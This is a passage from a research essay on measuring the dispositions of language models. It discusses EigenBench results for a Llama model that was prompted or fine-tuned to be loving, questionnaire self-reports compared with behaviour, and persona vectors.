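| Llama 3.1 8b with the loving prompt | 1579 |
| Llama 3.1 8b fine-tuned to be loving | 1573 |
| Gemma 3 4b | 1468 |
| Qwen 2.5 7b | 1447 |
| Mistral 7b | 1434 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 1426 |

Training moved Llama from last place almost to the top. The trained and untrained versions differ only in that training, so the change in weights caused the 147-point gap. A gap between Gemini and Grok can't be traced to a specific cause in this way, because the two models differ in many ways. The Llama result is good evidence that training can give a model a tendency that appears without being prompted.

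The test has weaknesses, though. EigenBench normally hides the criteria from the models that answer, but here the judges used the same constitution that served as the prompt and the training target. Most of its criteria are about tone, favouring answers that are calm, patient and supportive, or that convey "quiet optimism", so the test can't separate a loving style from a loving choice. The two loving versions were also judges, and converting their ratings back into trust scores shows that they had 52% of the weight in the consensus.

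The scores of 1579 and 1573 are practically equal. That doesn't mean the prompt and the training did the same thing, and it can't show whether either effect would survive a new system prompt. Laid out as a crossed design, the experiment has an empty cell:

| | No added prompt | Loving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1426 | 1579 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 1573 | Not tested |

If the two effects simply added up, the fine-tuned model with the loving prompt would be 300 points above the original (147 + 153). If both push the model towards the same ceiling, it would be barely above 1579. (The actual ratings would shift a little, because a new entrant changes the average.)

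The cells with other personas are more important. One would give the original and the fine-tuned Llama the same set of new system prompts, such as a gardener, a tax adviser and an impatient editor, and measure the gap under each. A gap that stayed near 147 points would show that the tendency lies in the weights and persists. If the gap vanished under any system prompt, training would only have changed the default. Replacing the loving prompt just gives back the original Llama, so the test there is whether its effect survives when a second persona follows it in the same prompt. To separate style from substance, the judges should also use criteria that were not used in training, preferably on dilemmas.

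This experiment would need few resources, and I think we would learn more about persistence from it than from rerunning the 25 cells. It would track the effects of a known change to the weights across different prompts, whereas the 25 cells start with a difference of unknown origin.

### What models report about themselves

Many studies of "model personality" use questionnaires instead of behaviour. EigenBench's results show that the two can give different results. For the eight models that rated themselves from 1 to 7, the correlation between self-ratings and EigenBench ratings is 0.39 for kindness, −0.35 for conservatism and 0.08 for deep ecology. With eight models, all three are compatible with no relationship.

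Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating of any model on kindness and conservatism, and tied for the lowest on deep ecology. These are very different values, so the low ratings probably reflect a cautious way of filling in questionnaires. Claude may have a stable tendency to rate itself modestly, but that tendency isn't a measure of any of the three values.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested the link between self-report and behaviour on a larger scale. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models standard questionnaires on personality and self-control, and collected 27 answers to each item by varying the system prompt and settings and repeating the questions. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they chose how many cards to turn over as the risk grew. Other tasks measured social bias, whether a model's confidence matched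 its accuracy, and whether it abandoned an answer to a moral dilemma after seeing the user disagree.

The training that turns models into assistants cut the variability of their personality questionnaire scores by 40% in a before-and-after comparison of six models. But only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant, and of those, 52% went in the direction seen in people, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better, with 64% of links in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen3 result was clearly better than chance.

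This is strong evidence against using questionnaires to measure dispositions, but much weaker evidence that models lack dispositions. A model could take risks very consistently and still describe itself inaccurately, and its behaviour doesn't have to be organised like a person's. If there were no links, about 5% should have been significant by chance, so the 24% may include real regularities that have no human counterpart.

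Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose strongly (coefficient 3.95), but the tendency to give in to the user hardly changed (0.03, p = 0.67). They reasonably interpret this as a failure of personas to affect behaviour. It may also show persistence of level, meaning that behaviour stays the same when a prompt is meant to change it. However, the task may have been too insensitive to detect a change, or the models may not have interpreted "agreeable" as giving in to the user.

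In EigenBench, by contrast, personas accounted for 79% of the variation. EigenBench's judges compared the wording of open-ended answers, whereas Han and colleagues counted choices. Perhaps personas change how models talk more than what they choose. If so, a test based on written answers would understate how stable a model's dispositions are across personas. Researchers could test this by giving the same models and personas both kinds of task.

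### Evidence from inside a model

When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for a tendency in its internal activity, for example by computing a *persona vector*. They have the model answer the same questions under prompts that ask for a trait and prompts that ask for its opposite, average its internal activity in each case, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. They can then measure how far the model's activity lies along that direction on other prompts, or push the activity along it and see whether the answers change.

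If fine-tuning in the Llama experiment had shifted the model's activity along a kindness direction, and the shift persisted under both the gardener and the impatient editor personas, it would be a plausible mechanism for the behavioural gap. Reversing that shift and seeing the kindness disappear would be stronger evidence, because it changes the suspected cause while keeping the prompt the same.

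A persona vector doesn't directly measure a model's values, however. Kind and unkind answers also differ in length and tone, so the vector may capture style, and the rewriting check is as necessary here as it is for the judges. Each vector is also specific to one model. Gemini's and Grok's internal activity have no common coordinates, so we can't compare how far each lies along a vector, and outsiders can't record the activity of most commercial models. Internal evidence is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of the same open model, while comparisons between developers still have to rely on behaviour.
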